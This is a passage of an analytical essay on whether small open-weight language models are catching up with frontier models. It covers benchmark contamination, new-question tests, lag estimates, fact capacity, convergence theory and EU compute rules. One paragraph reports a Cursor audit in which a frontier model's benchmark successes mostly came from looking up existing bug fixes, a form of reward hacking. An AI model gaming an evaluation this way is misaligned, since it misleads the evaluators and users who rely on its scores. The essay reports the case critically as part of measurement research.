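*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also has unusually direct evidence of contamination. The researchers gave four public base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers. Over many runs, it reproduced 96 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with the official solutions. One copy included the original's misspelling of "example" as "examble".

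The researchers then marked every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85 to 69 percent, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points, so a good score doesn't require leaked questions. The adjustment is harsh, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of those problems anyway. The test can also miss contamination, because a model may have learned an answer even if it never reproduces the question.

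Tests found fairly little contamination for MMLU-Pro and GPQA, on which much of the evidence for catch-up depends. No model reproduced more than 0.4 percent of MMLU-Pro. ERNIE reproduced 35 percent of GPQA, but the other three models reproduced none. Still, anyone who builds a model on a contaminated base model inherits the contamination, usually without knowing it.

### Tests with new questions

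The cleanest way to measure the effect is to write a new test that is as hard as the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular set of word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models, and matched them to the originals in the number of steps and the size of the answers.

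Three checks suggest that the new problems are similar to the old ones from GSM8K. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models from before GSM8K's publication also did about equally well on both sets. A model that did much worse on the new problems had therefore probably learned something specific to the old ones.

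The largest drops were about 8 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models scored lower at almost every size, while frontier models' scores fell little or not at all. Models that were more likely to generate the original questions word for word also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised some of the questions.

Frontier developers may have cleaned their data more carefully, but the researchers doubt that this is the main reason. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop on new questions, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just that model. More likely, the largest model had also seen the original questions but could solve new ones equally well. If so, contamination inflates scores most for models that are too weak to solve the problems on their own, and these are often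 small.

The small models' ability was still mostly real. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 6 points lower on the new problems than on the old benchmark, but it solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times the parameters. The old benchmark had exaggerated Phi-2's ability, but the small model had caught up with the large one at this kind of problem.

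Grade-school problems are now too easy to separate good models. MaxxBench, published in October 2026, applies a similar idea to programming agents, which are models that complete tasks by running commands and editing files. It takes 89 tasks from an existing benchmark and changes the requirements or the starting code, for example by demanding lowercase file names. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the test and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 76 to 63 percent and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 84 to 68 percent. These drops are larger than any on GSM1k, but the changed tasks may also be somewhat harder. Both models are far too large for a consumer machine, so the result is little evidence of whether small models lose more.

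Studies that include small models have mixed results. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered questions in increasingly severe ways. Microsoft's small phi4-mini fell from 72 to 41 percent and OpenAI's o4-mini from 98 to 65 percent. Both lost a little over 30 points, but this was a larger share of phi4-mini's original score. Both did reasonably well until the most severe level, which included questions with impossible premises. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) changed the numbers in school mathematics problems. The larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models lost less than the smaller one, but among Google's Gemma 3 models, the larger ones lost more.

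Among the smallest models, the wording of a question can affect accuracy more than the number of parameters does. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy when the same test was presented in different ways. When the models had to classify texts as positive or negative, the gap was 8 points for Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 50 points for a Mistral model almost twice as large. Two such models could get the same score with one prompt and differ by tens of points with another.

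Frontier models' scores can also be too high. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports an audit by Cursor, which makes a programming tool. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software bugs that people have since fixed, 63 percent of the successful solutions by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max came from looking up the existing fix. Its score dropped sharply once Cursor blocked access to the project's history and most of the internet. But Zhang, Jin and colleagues found no clear sign of contamination in frontier models' results on the 2025 AIME competition.

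### Public and private benchmarks

Another solution is to keep the questions secret. An online analysis from 2026 compared how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on nine public and eight private benchmarks. Closed models are available only through the developer's service. The best open-weight models were about four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and about eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

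The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, they counted the months between the first closed model to pass it and the first open-weight model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. They assigned each lag to the release date of the open-weight model, counted each pair of models only once per benchmark, and drew a smooth trend through about 110 results.

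Many benchmarks lack scores for some important models, so the first model on record to pass a score threshold may not have been the first capable of passing it. The analysts excluded a threshold if an untested model would probably have changed the result much. They had Claude Opus 4.7 make these judgements and overruled it in some cases, always to include a result it had rejected.

The method measures lag only where open-weight models have already caught up. It shows how far back one has to go to find closed models as good as the best open-weight models of the day. It can't show how long open-weight models will take to match the newest closed models, which could be longer than the measured lag.

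The larger lag on private tests is consistent with contamination and tuning, but the analysts mention another possible cause. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. Some of these companies run the models with errors that slightly lower answer quality, and testers may not notice. This would make open-weight models look worse on private tests than they are.

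The private tests are not all fully private either. OpenAI had access to much of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and closed models may have been exposed to ARC-AGI puzzles when testers sent the questions to the developers' servers. Both would make the lag look too long. The public and private groups also contain different kinds of tasks, and all three benchmarks the analysts class as reasoning tests are private. Some of the difference of about four months may therefore come from the tasks rather than from secrecy. Even so, the analysts suspect that the lag in real work is longer than on the private tests, because developers also train on tasks that resemble the ones in those tests.

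Epoch AI's analysis covers open-weight models of every size and finds an average lag of six to seven months on fixed benchmarks. If public tests overstate small models' progress by the same four months, the lag becomes ten to eleven months. This is fairly close to the 12.4 months that Epoch AI measured on LM Arena, where users ask their own questions. The agreement is only suggestive, since developers can also tune a model to users' tastes.

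### How many facts fit into a small model

Secret questions can't remove one disadvantage of small models, which is that they have less room for facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models on artificial collections of facts, so that the researchers knew exactly how much information there was to learn. They measured it in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The models could store about two bits per parameter, even when each parameter took up only eight bits of memory. At this rate, a model with 4 billion parameters can hold

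4 × 10^9 parameters × 2 bits = 8 × 10^9 bits

or about 1 GB of facts. For comparison, the researchers estimate that 14 billion bits, the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model, is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

This is an upper limit. Real models know much less, partly because they also need parameters for grammar and reasoning. They also have to see a fact many times to store it well, and most facts are rare on the web. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024), the number of facts a model could store grew in proportion to its size. It also grew with repeated training, until the model had seen the data about 1,000 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites that study's estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

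Li tested recall directly with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, such as the year in which a little-known museum opened. Knowing what museums are narrows such a date to perhaps 500 plausible years. Choosing the right one still takes about nine bits, and no amount of reasoning can supply them. For 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers followed a simple line:

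accuracy = 0.159 × log10(N) + constant

Here N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large scores about 16 percentage points higher. On this line, a typical 4-billion-parameter model would get about 34 percent of the questions right and a 30-billion-parameter model about 48 percent. GPT-4, first released in 2023, got 69 percent. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted recall better than the active number, so experts left idle to save compute still seem to store facts.

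Li then asked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. If the densing law applied to facts, the effective size of a model with a given number of parameters would double about every 3.5 months, and its accuracy would rise by about 1.3 points per month. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by only 0.13 points per month, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Better training has made small models much better at reasoning, but it has hardly increased the number of obscure facts they know.

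Li's test probably exaggerates the effect of size somewhat. Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions, and removed about 15 percent of the questions because a smaller model had answered correctly where a larger one had failed. This makes scores more likely to rise steadily with model size. Models that tend to decline to answer when unsure also score lower than those that guess. But these problems can't easily explain why accuracy barely rose over almost three years.

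The same contrast appears within a single model. Before post-training, Hunyuan-4B scored 87 percent on GSM8K and 74 percent on MMLU, but only 4 percent on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. Tencent's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6 percent on SimpleQA. A composite index with few questions of this kind will give a small model the same score as a larger one that knows far more.

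Search tools can make up for part of this, because a model can look up facts it has not stored. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) tested four open-weight models on questions from health research. All four answered more accurately with tools, including a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters. The largest gain, for a much bigger model, was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the improvement may have come from finding the published conclusions, since these runs did not use the study's stricter setting.

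Looking things up also takes memory, because the search results have to be stored while the model processes them. A model that only just fits on a graphics card has little room for them. The model also has to generate the right search and recognise a bad source, which is harder in a field it has little knowledge of. Search therefore helps most with isolated facts, such as a date or a dosage, and less when a task depends on connecting many facts that the user hasn't mentioned.

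### Long tasks and unfamiliar problems

Small differences in reliability grow over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't correct its mistakes, it completes n steps without an error with probability

p^n

Two models that get 99 percent and 97 percent of steps right look almost equal on a benchmark of single steps. But if any mistake fails the task, the first model completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time and the second only 5 percent. Real agents can notice a mistake and try something else, so the outcome also depends on how well a model recovers.

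Some small models recover badly from errors. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined agents that call a tool, get an error message, and then make the same call again. Within each model family, the larger model was less prone to this in both test environments. This was because the larger models were less inclined to copy what was already in their context, not because they understood the error message better. A line fitted through all the results suggests that the problem would disappear at about 38 billion parameters, but the researchers warn against relying on this estimate because it is about ten times the size of the largest model they tested. The finding therefore applies only to models with a few billion parameters.

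Larger small models can do well on tasks that involve tools. Qwen3.5 27B, for example, did better on them than GPT-5 set to medium effort. But Muse Glimmer fell much further behind Qwen3.8 27B when Artificial Analysis introduced longer and harder tasks. Small models can evidently be good at long tasks, but you can't tell from an average score which ones are.

On unfamiliar problems, even very large open-weight models can be far behind closed ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026) had models look for flaws in research papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77 percent of the known flaws. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, found 52 percent, even though it has 743 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as the largest small models. The six open-weight models together found fewer distinct flaws than GPT-6 Astra alone. But GLM-5.3 came close on the 47 most serious flaws, finding 42 to GPT-6 Astra's 45.

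New problems also have the advantage that no model can have trained on them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a project that tests models on recent mathematics competitions and on questions it writes each month from new research papers. It doesn't let models search the web while answering the research questions, because they could find the paper with the answer. Such tests would show more clearly than MMLU-Pro or GPQA how much small models have caught up, if testers ran small models on the questions as soon as they appeared.

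### When a small model is good enough

Many tasks don't require a small model to match a larger one. Once a model is good enough to sort customer messages by subject or turn notes into a table, a better model adds little. Small models also have an advantage when a computer can check the answer, because each attempt takes little compute and they can try several times. Gaps in a small model's knowledge of obscure subjects, such as a little-known museum, hardly matter for such work.

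A weaker model can suit the user better. One programmer with access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 sometimes chooses the small model because it handles much of the tedious work but needs close supervision, which keeps the programmer familiar with the code. This is one person's experience, but price and privacy may lead others to the same choice. Some users prefer the larger model regardless of scores. Cloutier and colleagues found that the open-weight Kimi K3 might beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on their own selection of benchmarks, but they still use Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better software around it.

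## Will small models catch up with the newest large models?

Small models will probably keep trailing the newest large models on most measures. They tend to match a frontier model's score within about a year of its release, but by then newer large models score higher. The gap will eventually shrink on tests with a maximum score, because the best models will approach that maximum. On measures without a maximum, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the gap can keep growing even while small models improve quickly.

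The lag in months is different from the gap, which is the difference between two models' scores on the same day. If the frontier improves at a steady pace,

gap = pace × lag

Frontier progress has sped up, so a constant lag in time means a growing gap in capability. Epoch AI calculates that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points per year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning.

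### The open-weight models close to the frontier are very large

Most published estimates of the lag are for the best open-weight models of any size. In October 2025, Epoch AI put their average lag since January 2023 at about three months, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points, but it sometimes disappeared. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

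Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months and 8 points behind the best models of any kind. To measure the lag, it took the best open-weight model on each day and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This standard is generous, because the open-weight model needed to come out ahead in only 5 percent of the simulated repetitions of the index. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. Six months fits the 8-point gap better, because the frontier gains 14 points per year and so takes about seven months to gain 8.

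The newest estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. For each open-weight model, it gives the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. Developers may have had unreleased models with these scores even earlier.

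A single release can change these figures a lot. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, the lag peaks at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between two and three and a half months. But *How far behind are open models?*, which reports the lag of eight to ten months on private tests, puts the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1, only a month after DeepSeek-V3. The lag also depends on the task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for cybersecurity, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for understanding photos of furniture assembly.

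None of these lags applies to a model that runs on a home computer. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 550 GB, which requires the memory of 18 high-end gaming cards. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in Barry's comparison, is about two thirds as large.

### Small models have a shorter lag but a larger gap

Epoch AI's study of gaming graphics cards put small models 6 to 12 months behind the frontier in 2025. Its capability scores also make it possible to compare the lag with the gap at two dates:

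| | June 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters |
| Its score | 123 | 145 |
| Best model at the time | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Its score | 130 | 157 |
| Gap | 7 points | 12 points |
| First model with about the small model's score | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) |
| Lag | 15 months | 11 months |

The 2026 small model lagged by four months less than the 2024 one, but it was further behind in points because scores were rising faster. At 6 points per year, a 15-month lag is a gap of 7.5 points, and at 14 points per year, an 11-month lag is a gap of about 13. Each column is based on one small model, the scores come from two editions of the index, and the margins of error are several points wide, so the exact figures could easily be different. The Qwen model is also slightly above the usual size limit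 for a small model.

In November 2026, Qwen3.8 27B scored 303 on the Progress Index, 34 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 below Claude Fable 5.2, the frontier model in early December. Ergo's higher score corresponds to a closed model from June, so Qwen3.8 27B was at least six months behind by early December. This is consistent with a lag of about a year but doesn't establish one.

Frontier models can also keep a commercial advantage even if the lag is small. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as perpetually catching up, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Once an open model can do a task, the price of that task drops sharply, but by then many users have moved on to harder tasks.

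### The argument that the gap has to shrink

There is a theoretical argument that gaps like these cannot last. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues compare frontier developers, who spend more every year, with a developer whose budget stays at 1,000 dollars. They call the second developer's models "meek". For both, they assume that loss depends on training compute C in the same way:

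L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

As in DeepMind's formula, training can reduce all of the loss except the constant, but each further reduction takes more compute than the last.

Three yearly growth factors complete the model. A dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, better algorithms multiply the value of that computation by 2.8, and frontier developers multiply their spending by 3.57. The developer with the fixed budget benefits only from the first two, so its effective compute grows 3.9-fold per year, while the frontier's grows 14-fold. Both start with 10^20 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take to be what 1,000 dollars can buy. After t years, the difference in loss is

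gap = 0.85 × (0.81^t − 0.66^t)

Both developers' models start with an avoidable loss of 0.85, which falls by 19 percent per year for the meek model and 34 percent per year for the frontier model. The table shows both losses over twenty years.

| Years | Avoidable loss, fixed budget | Avoidable loss, frontier | Gap | Lag | Frontier budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | $1,000 |
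| 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.6 years | about $70,000 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 4.8 years | about $340 million |
| 20 | 0.01 | close to 0 | 0.01 | 9.6 years | about $110 trillion |

At first, the frontier developer's extra spending gives its model a visible advantage. The gap peaks after 3.3 years, when the frontier model has little avoidable loss left and the meek model, trained on a fixed budget, is still improving. Gundlach and colleagues count from when that budget was enough to train a state-of-the-art model, which for 1,000 dollars was around 2017. For a budget like that of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, perhaps 25,000 to 50,000 dollars, the peak would have come in the early to mid-2020s. The timing is sensitive to the scaling exponent: with 0.057, from the older scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, the gap takes about ten years to peak.

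The assumptions can't hold for as long as the last row requires, because the frontier budget would then be about as large as the world economy. This barely weakens the argument, since the difference in loss hardly changed when Gundlach and colleagues assumed that growth in spending would slow or stop after five years.

The lag column is a bigger problem for anyone who takes the argument to mean that small developers catch up. The lag grows by almost half a year every year, so after twenty years the meek model only matches what the frontier had achieved almost ten years earlier. The gap is small because the frontier's loss has barely fallen since then.

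It is also debatable whether 0.01 is a small difference. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much human text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5 percent chance of error. The number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the gap in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. That is 13 tokens at the gap's peak, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. The number grows, as they say it should, but 220 tokens is only a long paragraph. A real reader would need far more text, because the ideal observer sees the exact probability each model gives to every token.

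### A fixed budget is different from a fixed size

The model describes "meek" developers, who have little money, but most small open-weight models come from developers with more. Alibaba trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with almost ten thousand times the compute that the meek developer starts with. A developer with a fixed budget can also train a larger model as compute gets cheaper, while a small model has to stay small enough to run on a consumer machine.

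In DeepMind's 2022 formula, a model's limited size adds about 0.11 to its loss at 30 billion parameters and 0.03 at a trillion. Training the smaller model for longer can't remove this difference of 0.08, but better methods could let a model do more with the same number of parameters. The densing law suggests that they do so for reasoning tests, while Li's questions about obscure facts suggest that they hardly help with knowledge.

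Gundlach and colleagues also model users who pay a fixed price per token. They assume that the size of model these users can afford grows ninefold per year, counting better methods as extra size. Since the best training compute for a model grows with the square of its size, the users' effective compute would grow more than 200-fold per year, far faster than the frontier's. They soon have access to the best model available, and the gap closes. *The Price of Progress* (2025), also from MIT, finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold per year. Even a fivefold fall gives 70-fold growth per year by the same calculation. But lower prices don't help people who run models on their own graphics card and are limited by its memory.

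Their evidence from actual models shows the same division. On MMLU-Pro, the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have moved much closer to the best models overall. When they compared models by parameter count, the data were inconclusive, though the gap appeared to be constant or growing. They regard parameter count as a poor proxy for training compute, because developers overtrain and distil small models. But the comparison by parameter count is the relevant one for whether small models are catching up, and it doesn't support convergence.

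### Measures with a maximum and measures without one

A year later, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, showed that the conclusion depends on how performance is measured. The paper compares a developer with a fixed budget, whose effective compute grows by a factor a each year, with one whose budget grows, so that its effective compute grows by a larger factor b. For each measure of performance, it checks whether the difference between the two eventually goes to zero.

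If the measure has a maximum and never falls as compute grows, the difference always goes to zero, because both developers approach the same limit and the slower one takes longer to get there. This applies to every benchmark scored from 0 to 100 percent. Convergence on such a benchmark is weak evidence of anything else, because it would happen anyway. Cloutier and colleagues avoid part of this problem by dividing the history of open models into eras and using the benchmarks that defined the state of the art in each.

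If the measure has no maximum, the two developers converge only when it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. To see why, take the logarithm of each developer's compute after t years:

log(a^t × C₀) = t × log a + log C₀

log(b^t × C₀) = t × log b + log C₀

The difference between these logarithms still grows every year. If we take the logarithm again, the difference settles at log(log b / log a), which is about 0.66 for growth factors of a = 3.9 and b = 14. So the gap becomes constant for a measure that grows like log log C, and stays or widens for any measure that grows faster.

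When compute rises a millionfold, from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP, its double logarithm rises only from 3.83 to 4.09. So the practical question is whether the measure has a maximum.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use the same coding agents. One has to check the agent's work every few hours and wants as many of these short tasks as possible to succeed. This engineer will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one, since neither can succeed more than 100 percent of the time. The other wants to hand over ever longer tasks while accepting a fixed failure rate, so a better model will always be useful.

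Both engineers' measures come from the same error rate. If a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, the number of steps it can complete with a 50 percent chance of success is roughly

n = 0.69 / ε

A model with an error rate of 1 percent manages 69 steps, and one with 0.5 percent manages 138. If both error rates fall by a factor of a hundred, the models manage about 6,900 and 13,800 steps. The difference between their error rates shrinks to 0.005 percentage points, so their accuracy converges, but the better model's lead in task length grows from 69 steps to about 6,900.

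To put rough numbers on this, Fogelson and colleagues use the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They assume that the frontier's horizon doubles every seven months, and that a developer with a fixed budget follows the same path from GPT-4 onwards at 55 percent of the speed. Their formulas give these values:

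| Start of | Horizon, frontier | Horizon, fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks, frontier | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9 hours | 1.2 hours | 87% | 53% |
| 2030 | 320 hours | 8 hours | 99% | 86% |
| 2035 | 120,000 hours | 220 hours | almost 100% | 99% |

By 2035, the two models are practically the same on one-hour tasks, but one can do decades of work unaided and the other a little over a month's. Fogelson and colleagues call these stylised estimates rather than forecasts, a reasonable caveat for figures that extend to 2035. The table also shows that the gap between models can stay large for years even on measures that are converging.

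In chess, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a more powerful computer adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat humans. But a stronger engine still beats a weaker one. Likewise, when models compete with each other, for example for a contract that goes to the best performer, a very small advantage can be enough to win every time.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open-weight models, with all sizes counted together, reach a given time horizon about 4.4 months after closed models, whose horizon doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If the lag stays constant, so does this ratio, but the difference in hours doubles every 5.5 months. Small models lag by about 11 months on Epoch AI's index. If that lag also held for long tasks, they would manage tasks only a quarter as long as frontier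 models can.

Mozilla also reports that the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in less than a year, but none of the lags measured on broad indexes suggests this.

### How the assumptions look at the end of 2026

The assumption that frontier spending grows 3.57-fold per year still looks about right. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold per year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

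The yearly factor assumed for algorithmic progress may be too low. Epoch AI estimates a sixfold yearly gain. At that rate, the gap in loss peaks earlier and lower, at 0.15 after 2.4 years, and falls to 0.03 after ten. Faster progress helps the developer with the fixed budget, as long as that developer gets all of the algorithmic improvements.

The weakest assumption is that all developers benefit equally from algorithmic progress, because frontier developers have become more secretive about their methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. If the developer with the fixed budget gets only a 1.7-fold gain from algorithms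 each year while the frontier still gets 2.8-fold, the gap after ten years is 0.21 instead of 0.09, and after twenty years it is still 0.06. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some shared progress is enough for convergence in the very long run, but that may be too late to matter for any decision today.

Methods can also spread without anyone publishing them. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by about a factor of two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. On this reading, both sped up because of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. If so, this kind of advantage lasts about a year, even between two very well-funded companies.

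Reinforcement learning raises a more basic problem. Gundlach and colleagues expect convergence because all models approach the same limit, perfect prediction of human text. But a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming problems can learn things that no human has written down, and nobody knows where its limit is. They accept this and say they are uncertain whether their model of convergence applies to such training. They add that in competitive settings, a developer with more compute might keep pulling ahead.

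Reinforcement learning has sped up progress at the frontier, but so far it has not left open-weight models permanently further behind. The lag averaged about three months before 2026 and four months afterwards, even though the frontier's pace had more than doubled. Distillation is one likely reason the lag has stayed this short, but it may not last. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could dominate by training their models directly on user feedback, which developers don't automatically receive when they release a model for others to download.

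### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Gundlach and colleagues' model also implies that the frontier's loss should fall more slowly each year. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the loss of OpenAI's base models, before reinforcement learning, on text from the company's private code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 released models. The rate of decline instead rose about sevenfold, from 0.022 per year between 2022 and early 2026 to 0.156 per year after that. In the nine months to November, loss fell by roughly 0.12, more than in the previous three years together.

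Loss on one company's code is a narrow measure, and its level can't be compared with the 1.7 in the formula. Still, the trend is the opposite of what the model predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as evidence that gains from pre-training have not levelled off. If frontier models are still far from the limit, they have not reached the point where extra spending brings little improvement, and the gap could widen before it shrinks.

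In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, gw argues, and then applied two years of research at once, along with compute it had not been using. If so, the slow period would be as unusual as the fast one, and the recent pace would not last. Averaged over the whole record, loss fell by about 0.04 per year. This explanation fits the public timeline well, but gw presents it as the default hypothesis rather than an established fact.

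It is also unclear how much the fall in loss adds to what users can do. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Epoch AI's capability index and another composite measure show no such break in trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. Small models with much higher loss can therefore still score close to large ones on reasoning tests, as many do.

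The largest open-weight models have kept up during this period. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release in November. The lag of small models has not been tracked as regularly, and the loss figures cover only OpenAI's models. If small models can't match the frontier's latest gains, the first sign would be that their lag on new, difficult tasks grows well beyond a year.

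## Which rules use training compute, and which small models do they cover?

The European Union and California both impose extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in California. Small models are generally below both thresholds. But most are above a lower EU threshold of 10^23 FLOP, so their developers have a few duties, mainly about copyright and documentation.

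### The European presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act's strictest model rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Because checking this directly would take a lot of testing, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total has such capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise.

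The provider is the company or person that develops a model and offers it in the EU under its own name. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must also evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The rules apply wherever the provider has its offices, and uploading a model to a public repository counts as offering it, so they also cover Chinese and American open-weight models.

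The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and took effect on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. It left the 10^25 figure and the duties of model providers unchanged. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it changed only a paragraph on codes of practice, which providers can choose to follow to show compliance. The Commission can no longer make such a code generally valid by approving it in a legal act.

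Providers have had to follow the model rules since August 2025, but the Commission could impose fines only from 2 August 2026, the day the rules became enforceable according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). A fine can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025, including Qwen3, into compliance.

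### How a provider can rebut the presumption

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a provider can contest the classification by showing that the model is not among the most advanced, for example with benchmark scores, or with forecasts of them if training is still under way. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, because it considers that the risk remains and the provider still has to manage it. The duties continue while the Commission considers the case and end if it accepts the argument. The provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts then change substantially.

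The comparison is with the most advanced models at the time, so the standard rises as those models improve. This should help developers of small models, which tend to be about a year behind the frontier. For example, training a dense model with 30 billion parameters on 60 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. If the model were a year behind the frontier, its developer could point to several clearly better ones.

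### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the strict category, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act gives the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
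- the training compute, or related measures such as cost and energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it gives new reasons.

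Designation may be hard to apply to small models. If a small model gains a dangerous ability a year after the first frontier model did, the most advanced models will be able to do more by then, so the small model's capabilities may not be equivalent to theirs. The Commission might still designate the model because of its impact, but the criteria for reach fit online services better than downloads. A model that people run on their own computers may have no registered users.

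### The Commission's power to change the number

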